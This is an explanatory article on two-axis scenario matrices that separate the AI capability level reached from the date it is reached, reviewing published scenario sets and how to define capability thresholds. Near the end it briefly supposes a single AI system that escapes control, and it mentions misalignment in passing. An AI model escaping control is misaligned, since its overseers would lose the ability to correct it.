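# Two-axis scenario matrices for AI progress: how to separate the capability level reached from the date of reaching it

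## What a capability-by-timing matrix is

A capability-by-timing matrix is a table for planning around the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Each row is a capability level, defined by a stated standard of what AI systems can do, and each column is a date. The table separates the question of how capable AI systems become from the question of when they get there. Public discussion of AI tends to answer both with a single year, which causes much confusion.

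A small matrix, still empty, looks like this:

| | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2032 | By the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1:** as good as most human experts at most tasks done on a computer | | | |
| **Level 2:** as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task | | | |
| **Level 3:** far better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task | | | |

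Each cell in the matrix pairs a capability level with a date. Ticking the cell for Level 2 under 2032 means claiming that at least one AI system will match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task by 31 December 2032. The claim needs a yes-or-no test, called the level's threshold. The level's arrival date is the first date on which a system passes that test. The claim does not cover how many people use the system or what happens to wages.

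One future usually fills several cells. Suppose Level 1 arrives in 2027, Level 2 in 2031 and Level 3 in 2040. That future fills the whole top row, the two right-hand cells of the middle row and only the last cell of the bottom row, so the ticks form a staircase. Some planners instead tick only the highest level AI has reached by each column's date. The 2032 column would then have one tick, at Level 2, instead of two. Either convention works if used consistently, though the first fits everyday claims of the form "such-and-such by 2032" more directly. A cell can also hold a probability or a description of the world at that point.

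### Scenarios and the two-by-two

The matrix comes from scenario planning, a family of methods for choosing a strategy when the future is uncertain. IMD, a business school, traces the modern form to the futurist Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation consultant who brought it to American military planners in the 1950s. Two decades later, Pierre Wack helped bring a version of it into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack, describes twelve years of trial and error aimed at changing how Shell's managers thought. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies the method to AI, splits the work into exploring possible scenarios and evaluating strategies across them.

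The best-known technique is the two-by-two matrix. In FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty*, participants list the forces driving change, rank them by importance and by uncertainty, and keep the one to three (usually two) that rank highest on both, which are called the critical uncertainties. Each becomes an axis between two extremes, and crossing two axes gives four scenarios, one in each corner. A port authority might cross growing or shrinking world trade with cheap or expensive fuel, then ask whether a new terminal makes sense in all four scenarios.

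Planners stop at two axes mainly because each added axis multiplies the number of combinations. Convergence Analysis counts 486 combinations in one study of AI and EU competition law, and 15,116,544 in another that used fourteen variables. It estimates that reasoning by hand stops being practical at around four to six cases.

A scenario describes a possible future for use in planning. A forecast is a judgement about what will happen, or how likely it is. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), most forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. Scenario work allows the system itself to change. A more formal school of scenario planning, described in EBSCO's *Scenario Planning*, uses computer models to try to attach probabilities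 to scenarios, but a scenario can be useful without one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, points out that defence planners argue about how probable a contingency is and prepare for it anyway. Similarly, a planner who gives Level 3 by 2028 a one in fifty chance may reasonably want to know what to do if it happens.

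The nine cells of a capability-by-timing matrix overlap, whereas the four scenarios in a classic two-by-two, like the port authority's, are mutually exclusive. A single AI future can fall in many cells, because a level reached by 2028 has also been reached by 2032, and a system that meets Level 3 also meets Levels 1 and 2.

### The two questions inside "timelines"

Among people who work on AI, a "timeline" is an estimate of when advanced AI will arrive. Timelines are usually for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of cognitive work. "Most", "matches" and "humans" are all open to interpretation, so anyone who uses the term "AGI" has to say which definition they mean.

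Suppose Ana says "AGI by 2032" and Ben says "AGI by 2045". If both mean Level 1, their forecasts are thirteen years apart, and evidence about the pace of progress bears on who is right. But if Ana means Level 1 and Ben means Level 2, then Ana has ticked the top row under 2032 and Ben the middle row under 2045, and both can be correct. Ben might even expect Level 1 in 2030, sooner than Ana does. Or they might differ on both what AGI means and how fast progress will be, with Ana expecting Level 2 in 2035. Their original statements fit all of these cases. Asking each of them for a date in every row would show which case applies.

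Real claims about when AGI arrives range from 2026 to 2050, and the dates alone don't show how much of that spread is disagreement about AI rather than about what "AGI" means. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI within two to three years and, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade the prediction "AGI 2027", notes that the annual *State of AI Report*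 made this prediction without defining AGI. The article compares it with the median date of 2050 from an expert panel, which defined AGI as outdoing top-tenth professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

Sarma and colleagues judge that definitions explain part of the disagreement over AGI, but that people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. A matrix can show what these people disagree about, though it will not make them agree.

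A year given on its own is ambiguous in two further ways. First, it doesn't specify which event is being dated. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. An arrival date in the matrix refers to when the capability first exists. Second, a year doesn't specify which statistic it represents. As *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* observes, a "two-year timeline" could be an average or some other point on a probability distribution, and anyone who thinks AGI might never come has no well-defined average.

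One response is to coin a stricter term. AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* quotes the definition: unaided machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". That covers plumbing as well as accounting, so it is a much higher bar than most uses of "AGI". (The surveys ask separately about full automation of labour, when every occupation becomes fully automatable, which respondents expect decades later than HLMI.) But "HLMI" also has an older, weaker meaning, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom: machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Even a careful report on definitions can confuse the two, as Sarma and colleagues do when they give the strict meaning in their summary but attach the weaker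 wording to the AI Impacts results in a later chapter.

Such slips have practical consequences. In 2024 wargames cited by Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI (the capability axis) and how much lead time they thought they had (the timing axis).

### Level, date and speed

Speed is how quickly AI moves from one capability level to the next. People often confuse it with the level itself or the date of reaching it. Hua and Belfield's study of EU competition law treated capability and speed as separate variables and measured speed as the time between benchmarks.

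A capability-by-timing matrix does not need a separate axis for speed, because the gap between the arrival dates of two rows shows it. The gap between two successive levels is the takeoff interval. In the future sketched earlier, with arrivals in 2027, 2031 and 2040, the takeoff intervals are four and nine years. An interval does not determine the dates, so three years from Level 2 to Level 3 could mean 2028 to 2031 or 2042 to 2045. A government would have much more time to prepare in the second case.

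How people define AGI affects how fast they appear to expect takeoff to be, as well as when they appear to expect AGI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra writes that takeoff speed classically means the time from AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to have a milder "AGI" in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect appear longer.

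For example, two people at the end of 2026 might both expect Level 1 in 2028, Level 2 in 2037 and Level 3 in 2039. The first calls Level 1 "AGI" and reports a two-year timeline and a slow, eleven-year takeoff. The second uses the term for Level 2 and reports an eleven-year timeline and a fast, two-year takeoff. They would take opposite sides in debates about both timelines and takeoff, even though they agree on every cell of the grid. To avoid this, Cotra suggests tying takeoff to what happens in the outside world, such as how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology makes in each calendar year.

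A threshold can also be set for the speed of progress, as in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the AI company Anthropic's safety commitments. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses this threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automated research is a plausible cause. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a wide range for this estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. This matters for estimating arrival dates, but it doesn't show which cell of the matrix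 applies, because progress could double in speed at any capability level.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

The time horizon is a common measure of present AI capability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is expected to complete with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

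Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the task length for the best models of their day at around 110 minutes. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that by November 2026 the figure for models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about a human work week. Taking a week as forty hours, that is about a twentyfold rise, though METR also changed its tasks in between.

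Two findings are reasons for care when using time horizons as the level axis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples are not equal steps in capability. The choice of tasks matters even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

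AI at the end of 2026 is strongest where a machine can check the answer. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Capability can vary widely even within one model. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

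Models lag further behind on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its employees' regular work, from graphic design to planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported a top average score of 65%. A later round included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

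In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Fable 5.2 is AGI, using a definition very close to Level 1 in the grid above, and answers "almost". Mollick had the model rebuild a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was childish. The model fixed each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but noticed none of them itself. On this evidence, AI is close to Level 1 but has not reached it, at least among publicly available models, and Levels 2 and 3 are further off. In a matrix from early 2025, a row for software tasks that take an expert a full day could now be marked as reached, at the 50% success rate.

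## Choosing between a fixed date, a fixed level and a full grid

Most published scenario sets hold one axis fixed rather than fill in the whole matrix. A fixed-date set covers a single column, such as the capability levels AI could reach by 2030. A fixed-level set covers a single row, such as the dates when AGI might arrive. Either takes less work to write than a grid of nine or twelve cells, and people in a workshop can remember all of it. A single row or column is enough for some decisions, but for others it leaves out the futures a planner should worry about most.

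### One date, several levels

The OECD, which advises the governments of its mostly wealthy member countries, published a fixed-date set in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four scenarios:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | About as capable as in 2025; does tasks that take people hours, but needs detailed prompting and checking |
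| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for well-scoped tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress Continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month, with humans setting the direction and the limits |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks, and can revise its own strategic goals |

Each scenario has a historical precedent. The precedent for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. The precedent for a slowdown is antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found most of what the existing methods could easily find. Moore's law is the precedent for continued progress, and DNA sequencing, where costs fell at an increasing rate, is the precedent for acceleration. Eight variants allow for other mixes of abilities. One is Forgetful AI,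 which is creative and good at checking its own reasoning but struggles to retain anything it learns after training.

The team interviewed nine technical experts. Their expectations for 2030 matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but all nine thought a much wider range was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. According to the OECD, the work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

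The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, also stops at 2030, but it varies the world around AI as well as AI itself. Its five scenarios score six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Three of the six give a fair idea of the set:

| Scenario | Progress to 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement |
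|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | slows | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | continues | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | continues | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | takes off | 5 | 4 | 5 |

This method dates from the office's first set of scenarios, which it built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The team started with five uncertainties and gave each one two extreme outcomes, making 32 combinations. It then checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. This technique is called morphological analysis, and it can handle more variables than a two-by-two matrix. Experts then voted for the five combinations they found most diverse and informative. The vote didn't measure likelihood, so a combination that lost may be just as likely as one that won.

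Both teams describe their scenarios by speed ("slows", "continues") and also by what AI can do in 2030. These look like two pieces of information, but they are one. Average speed is:

(capability in 2030 − capability now) ÷ (years from now to 2030)

All the scenarios in a set start from the same present and cover the same number of years, so choosing a level for 2030 also fixes the average speed of progress. The score tables in the OECD paper list each scenario's 2030 scores on nine abilities, with the change since 2025 in a row below. Apart from rounding, that change is the 2030 scores minus the same 2025 scores in every scenario. This is true even without a numerical scale. If two runners start together and stop at the same moment, the one further down the road ran faster on average.

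A 2030 column therefore can't distinguish a slow climb from a dead end. Here are three futures, using the levels from the sample grid in the previous section and showing the highest level AI has reached by each date:

| | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent plateau | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Slow climb | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Late breakthrough | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

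A scenario set that stops at 2030 puts all three in the same scenario, although they differ greatly for anyone planning a school system or a pension fund.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their trajectories could play out over other timescales, and that some of their experts expect fairly slow progress to 2030 but the Progress Accelerates level in later decades. A 2030 column groups those experts with a sceptic who thinks AI will never reach that level. The Government Office for Science does better by giving each scenario a short "Outlook to 2040". The outlook for Slow Burn includes the possibility that new kinds of AI model will have far larger effects later. But this is only a paragraph at the end of the scenario, and the detailed work on jobs, security and adoption all concerns 2030.

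Fixing the date at 2030 also leaves out the path AI took to its 2030 level. AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau (an example in the OECD paper), or it could climb steadily and reach the same level in 2030. In the first case people have had three years to get used to the most capable systems, while in the second those systems are new to them. The UK set partly shows this difference. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, but AI reaches that level "by 2030" in the first and "from 2029 onwards" in the second.

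A fixed date suits a plan that ends on that date, such as a five-year budget. Even then, some scenarios stop being plausible as the date approaches. The Progress Stalls scenario is already obsolete because it put the time horizon for software tasks at about four hours in 2030, and the best models had reached about a work week by November 2026.

### One level, several dates

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care partly switched the British scenarios from a fixed date to a fixed capability level. In a case study that the Government Office for Science includes with its scenarios, the department assumed high AI capability, reasoning that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the open question was how the health system would deploy and govern it. So it kept only the three scenarios with capable AI and extended each one further into the future. It did not delay the arrival of capable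 AI, which still comes by 2030 in all three.

Korinek (2023) varies the arrival date in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine that gives economic policymakers three scenarios. The baseline and aggressive scenarios differ only in when AGI arrives, which is in twenty years in the baseline and five in the aggressive one. Korinek uses AGI to mean AI that can perform all human work tasks. In the third scenario, business as usual, AI automates some tasks, and the workers it displaces move into new jobs that are more productive on average.

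These scenarios rest on two views of the human brain. On one view, there is no upper limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, so workers can keep moving on to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones. This has been the pattern since the Industrial Revolution, and it leads to business as usual. On the other view, there is a limit, and machines will eventually reach it. The two views differ on the level AI can reach, while the choice between five years and twenty concerns the date.

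Korinek and Donghyun Suh ran all three scenarios through a standard macroeconomic model of automation. Output grew much faster in both AGI scenarios than under business as usual. Wages rose at first in all three, while labour was still scarce, but collapsed in the AGI scenarios as the economy came close to AGI. Since both AGI scenarios reach the same level, a finance ministry can compare them to see that the date changes whether it has five or twenty years to redesign taxes and benefits for the same collapse in wages.

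A single row gives no information about levels below it. Business as usual has to cover many futures, including one where AI does 90% of office work by 2030 but never manages the rest, and one where AGI arrives in sixty years. Korinek gives each scenario a probability of more than 10%, which is a reason to take all of them seriously but leaves most of the probability unassigned.

Dates counted from the day of writing also drift, a problem that calendar years avoid. AGI in five years meant 2028 when the article appeared in December 2023. Korinek's slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), put AGI "within 3-5 years" instead, which from October 2024 means 2027 to 2029. The slower scenario is still AGI within 20 years, so its deadline has slipped by a year only because time has passed.

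Convergence Analysis also fixes the level, at what it calls transformative AI, and concentrates on scenarios where this arrives within a few years. These scenarios are at the left-hand end of one row of the matrix. It focuses on them because they leave little time to prepare. If transformative AI is a century away, there is plenty of time for research, but if it is two years away, preventing a calamity may take immediate and drastic action around the world.

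That seems a sensible priority for a small research group, but the row is a problem because Convergence Analysis defines transformative AI by its effects, as AI that causes "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". Convergence Analysis distinguishes the date someone develops such AI from the date it transforms society. But by its own definition, AI isn't transformative until society has changed, so the arrival date depends on how fast people adopt the technology. Very different levels of capability could also qualify because, as Convergence Analysis stresses, fairly narrow systems could transform society without AGI. A row like this is useful for thinking about upheaval, but a planner can't learn from it what the AI can do.

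### When the axis is speed

Some scenario sets use the speed of progress as an axis instead of choosing between level and date. *The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, arranges five scenarios by two variables. One is whether a single dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. The other is the speed of progress, from "fast" to "gradual". At the fast end, automated AI research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, while at the gradual end progress "plateaus" and gives way to narrower systems.

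But gradual progress may reach Level 3 in 2045, while a plateau below Level 3 never reaches it. Someone who hears that progress will be "gradual" in this sense doesn't know whether to prepare for superhuman AI that arrives late or for none at all.

The scenarios fit poorly on an axis with only two ends. In Plateau, AI hits technical limits. In Big AI, according to CFG, the automation of AI research makes steady, moderate progress, slower than in the fast scenarios but ahead of the "stagnant" Plateau. Both presumably have to go at the gradual end. Plateau alone has two endings with different levels of capability. One company bets on an enormous training run, which brings only modest gains in the first ending and a significant jump in the second.

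This is partly because of how CFG chose its variables. It cut a list of 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations before pruning. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research and development at least threefold, which is a capability level with no date attached. CFG also considered including whether a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, which would measure speed directly. It left this out because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance of misalignment, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. The fast/gradual axis therefore seems to depend more on whether AI reaches a certain level than on how quickly it gets there.

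The stories are dated year by year, so a reader can follow a rapid takeoff in some detail, but none of them shows the same takeoff starting in 2040.

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook last updated in August 2026, goes further and claims that its three 36-month projections differ only in speed. The institute gives Plateau a 5% chance, Continued Pace 50% and Accelerated Pace 45%.

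But because its window has a fixed length, this is another fixed-date set, like the two that end in 2030. The institute describes its scenarios largely by capability level. Under Continued Pace, AI agents carry out multi-step work with moderate supervision, while under Accelerated Pace they manage complex projects with minimal human help.

The institute attaches its probabilities to 33 policy measures. If both Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace call for a measure, it adds their probabilities and labels the measure "Conditional (95%)". Emergency measures for a rapid fall in revenue from labour taxes get 45% because only Accelerated Pace calls for them.

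But 45% is the chance that such measures become necessary within 36 months. Continued Pace could bring the same collapse in tax revenue in 2033. If a treasury looks only at the 45%, it can't tell whether the other 55% means "never" or "four years later", and it would plan very differently for each.

### A model with separate dimensions

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), the fourteen-variable study mentioned earlier, lists capability, takeoff speed and timeframe as three separate dimensions. The other eleven include race dynamics, governance and who develops the AI. The fourteen dimensions have 47 possible values in total, called conditions, which Kilian and colleagues combined by morphological analysis, as the UK team did.

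In principle, this is the cleanest separation of level from date in any of these sets, but the definitions in the accompanying document are less clean. *Definitions for Conditions* describes four levels of capability, from AI much like today's to "high general" AI that matches humans in all domains. The top level also includes AI that goes on to improve itself into superintelligence, which the document calls the standard hard takeoff, so the definition of a level contains an assumption about speed. The takeoff dimension, where a fast takeoff belongs, defines only one slow and two moderate versions.

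The timeframe dimension has a different problem, which is that it dates only one capability level, HLMI. Here HLMI means AI that can complete most of a human's cognitive tasks, a much weaker definition than the one in the AI Impacts surveys. If capability stays low, HLMI doesn't arrive, so "low capability" contradicts "HLMI in less than 20 years". The method includes a step for removing such contradictions, but a planner still can't use this dimension to say when any other level arrives.

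The time bands are also badly worded. The first is "before 2040" and the second runs from 2035 to 2070, so 2037 falls in both. The third is headed "Greater than 50 years", but its definition again puts HLMI before 2040, which looks like a copying error. An expert who read the definitions closely would have struggled to answer.

Kilian and colleagues asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition separately, then scored each pair of conditions by averaging the ratings. This can overstate how likely a pair is. Suppose experts think AGI is 60% likely and an early timeframe 40% likely. The average is 50%, but the chance of both together cannot be more than 40%, and it could be far lower if most of the experts expect AGI to come late. Naming level and date separately was a good start, but a usable cell also requires asking experts about the combination directly.

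### What to prepare for, and how long there is

The argument for separating the axes is that the capability level determines what people will have to cope with, while the date determines how long they have to prepare.

Suppose a government wants to replace its payroll taxes before AI reaches Level 2, and the reform will take eight years from first draft to full effect. The latest safe starting date is the arrival date minus eight years:

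| Level 2 arrives | Reform must start by | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2022 | Too late; emergency measures only |
| 2035 | 2027 | Start almost immediately |
| 2045 | 2037 | Ten years to spare |

A scenario set that ends in 2030 contains only the first row, where the reform can no longer help. Starting promptly does the most good in the second row, but in a 2030 column that row looks like a world where Level 2 hasn't arrived and nothing needs to be done. This is the strongest practical reason to include late columns in the matrix. Slow preparation, such as changing power grids and tax systems or training doctors, may have to start now even for a distant date.

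Some decisions need only one column or row of the grid. A department that has to spend its budget by 2030 can work from the 2030 column. An AI company that wants certain safeguards in place whenever its models reach a given level can base its rule on the row for that level. But if the safeguards take years to develop, the company will also want some idea of when its models will reach that level.

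Climate research offers a precedent. For a long time, researchers usually presented projections by picking a greenhouse gas emissions scenario and showing the climate in a given year, such as 2100. The *Sixth Assessment Report* (2021) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also organises many of its findings by "global warming level", meaning 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 °C above the 1850–1900 average. To describe a 2 °C world, researchers find the period when each climate simulation passes 2 °C, whether early or late in the century, and compare heat, rainfall and drought across those periods. They estimate separately when each emissions scenario would reach 2 °C.

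Fixing the level lets people agree on its effects while they disagree about when it will be reached. At 2 °C of warming, a heatwave that used to come once a decade would come between five and six times a decade. A city can use that figure to plan its hospitals without first settling how quickly the world will cut emissions. The figure remains useful when emissions forecasts change.

That second benefit might be worth even more for AI, where forecasts of dates change within months. A careful account of what Level 2 makes possible would still hold if its expected arrival moved from 2035 to 2031, whereas a scenario called "AI in 2035" would need rewriting. The analogy with climate is weaker on measurement, because thermometers measure temperature but there is no agreed way to measure AI capability.

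### The same level in a different decade

Even in climate research, the effects of warming depend on more than the level reached. Oceans and ice sheets take centuries to respond, so sea level at 2 °C depends on how long the planet has been warm. The harm also depends on how rich and well governed the affected societies are. The IPCC accounts for these social differences with a separate set of social and economic storylines, the Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which CFG names as one of the models for its own work.

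Nearly all of AI's effects depend on society in this way, which raises a serious objection to separating the axes. Reaching Level 2 in 2028 could be so different from reaching it in 2045 that putting both in the same row is misleading.

By 2045 there may be many more chips, so companies could run many more copies of the same system on the day it appears. There may also be capable robots for it to control. A late arrival could also bring a faster takeoff. *Definitions for Conditions* includes the possibility of a "compute overhang", where a new algorithm makes far better use of existing computing power and capabilities jump. If that algorithm arrives later, it will have more computing power to use.

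Institutions and adoption will also differ. If Level 2 arrived in 2028, laws, schools and companies would still be designed for a world without it. By 2045, firms might have spent twenty years reorganising around weaker AI, or they might not have. The extra time would help only those that used it. In its outlook for Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science thinks organisations could be better prepared for a late breakthrough or could be caught off guard.

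An International Monetary Fund workshop in December 2025, co-organised by Korinek, provides some evidence on how much adoption matters when the capability level stays the same. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that about fifty participants discussed two scenarios. In both, AI could perform a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, so both start from the same cell of a capability-by-timing matrix. They differed only in how fast the economy absorbed AI.

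The participants still arrived at two quite different scenarios. In the slow-adoption scenario, regulation and public resistance held some industries back, and older workers kept their jobs more often than younger ones. In the rapid-adoption scenario, job losses were large enough to threaten the repayment of household debts and the banks that held them. Participants concluded that the main uncertainty was how quickly and widely AI would be adopted. That conclusion partly reflects the exercise's design, because the organisers had removed uncertainty about capability before the discussion began. But the two scenarios show that fixing a capability level and a date still leaves much of the outcome open.

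The British scenarios support the same conclusion. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score and dates about a year apart, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. This difference comes mainly from whether people use AI to assist workers or to replace them, and from who controls the leading models.

A planner therefore cannot write one description of the world for each capability level and reuse it for every date, as the simplest argument for separating the two assumes. Two parts of that argument still hold. Preparation time can be calculated without knowing what the world will look like when the level arrives, and some consequences do follow closely from the level. If AI is as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, ordinary professionals will struggle to check its work, whether the year is 2028 or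 2045.

The objection is also a weak argument for returning to a single axis. Saying that 2028 and 2045 would be different means holding the capability level fixed and changing the date, and a single axis from "slow" to "fast" doesn't allow that comparison.

One way to fill in a full grid with less writing is to describe each row and each column once. The row descriptions cover whatever follows from the capability level alone, and the column descriptions cover the likely state of chips, robots, law and adoption at each date. Each cell then contains only what arises from the combination. A three-by-three grid takes six general descriptions and nine short notes, instead of nine full scenarios.

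The columns can't be entirely independent of the rows, though. Institutions in 2045 will look different if Level 1 arrived in 2028 than if it arrived in 2044. And since each cell of the sample grid means "by" a date, "Level 2 by the end of 2045" covers both a world that has had such systems since 2029 and one that has only just got them. A cell that describes a world, rather than recording a yes or a probability, should therefore give the assumed arrival date of its own level and of every level below it.

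## Defining the capability levels

Recording an arrival date for a level requires a way to tell when AI has reached it. The sample grid's Level 1, "as good as most human experts at most tasks done on a computer", is too loose for this. A judge who pictures an AI system answering customers' emails might say it has reached Level 1, while a judge who pictures the same system running a three-month software project might say it hasn't, and both readings fit the definition.

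A usable threshold answers eight questions:

1. Which tasks count, and what share of them must the system manage?
2. Do physical tasks count?
3. Which people set the standard?
4. How often must the system succeed?
5. How much may it cost, and how long may it take?
6. What help may the system have, and what help may the people have?
7. Must one system do everything, or may several share the work?
8. Who judges the result, and on what evidence?

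### What depends on the answers

Definitions of capability levels can easily leave the share of tasks vague. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) requires a given standard on "most" cognitive tasks but deliberately sets no percentage. Morris and colleagues expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

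DeepMind's definition of AGI leaves out physical tasks, on the grounds that a robot body makes a system more general but isn't necessary for AGI. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) suggests that top marks on all nine of the OECD's scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, and two of those scales cover handling objects and robots. A highly capable AI system with no body could therefore count as AGI by DeepMind's definition but fall well short of the OECD's benchmark.

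A capability level defined by how long tasks take people depends on which people are timed. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced METR's time horizon, compared two groups of programmers on real problems in METR's code. On one problem, a staff member who maintained the code needed 5 minutes and an outside contractor needed 81. Across the problems compared, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. "AI can do tasks that take a person an hour" is therefore a much stronger claim if the person already knows the code.

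Even careful writers use comparison groups inconsistently. Morris and colleagues measure their higher levels against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate people. But they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, even though most people don't have the relevant skill.

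A capability threshold should state a success rate that competent people could meet. Requiring AI never to fail would be unfair, because people fail too. On the longer tasks in METR's original set, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, partly because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early.

Without a cost limit, a system that spends a million dollars on computing to do a hundred-dollar job would qualify for the level. This hardly mattered in 2025, when more than 80% of the successful AI runs in METR's tests cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have. It matters more if developers buy better results with more computing. The definition also needs a separate time limit because, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

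Tools can distort both sides of the comparison between people and AI. If the people may use the latest AI tools, the threshold rises with every new model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, though they admit that this is a little like calling someone more intelligent because they own a calculator.

Capability scales also differ in whether they rate a single system or the whole field. The OECD rates the state of the art across the field, so if one system could do everything an accountant does and another everything a lawyer does, it would credit AI with both. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind rate one system at a time, and neither system would get credit for both. A ministry worried about jobs can reasonably use the OECD's approach, because employers can buy two products. Someone worried about what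 a single system could do if it escaped control needs DeepMind's approach.

Finally, the judges must be people who would agree with each other. When METR's code maintainers graded the same work, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. The threshold's definition should also include the version of any test it uses, because new tasks can change old results. When METR expanded its task set in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Each estimate changed somewhat, though most stayed within the original margins of error (METR, 2026).

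### A scale for each ability

Few planners write their levels from nothing. Most borrow a ladder, meaning a ready-made series of levels, and there are four main kinds.

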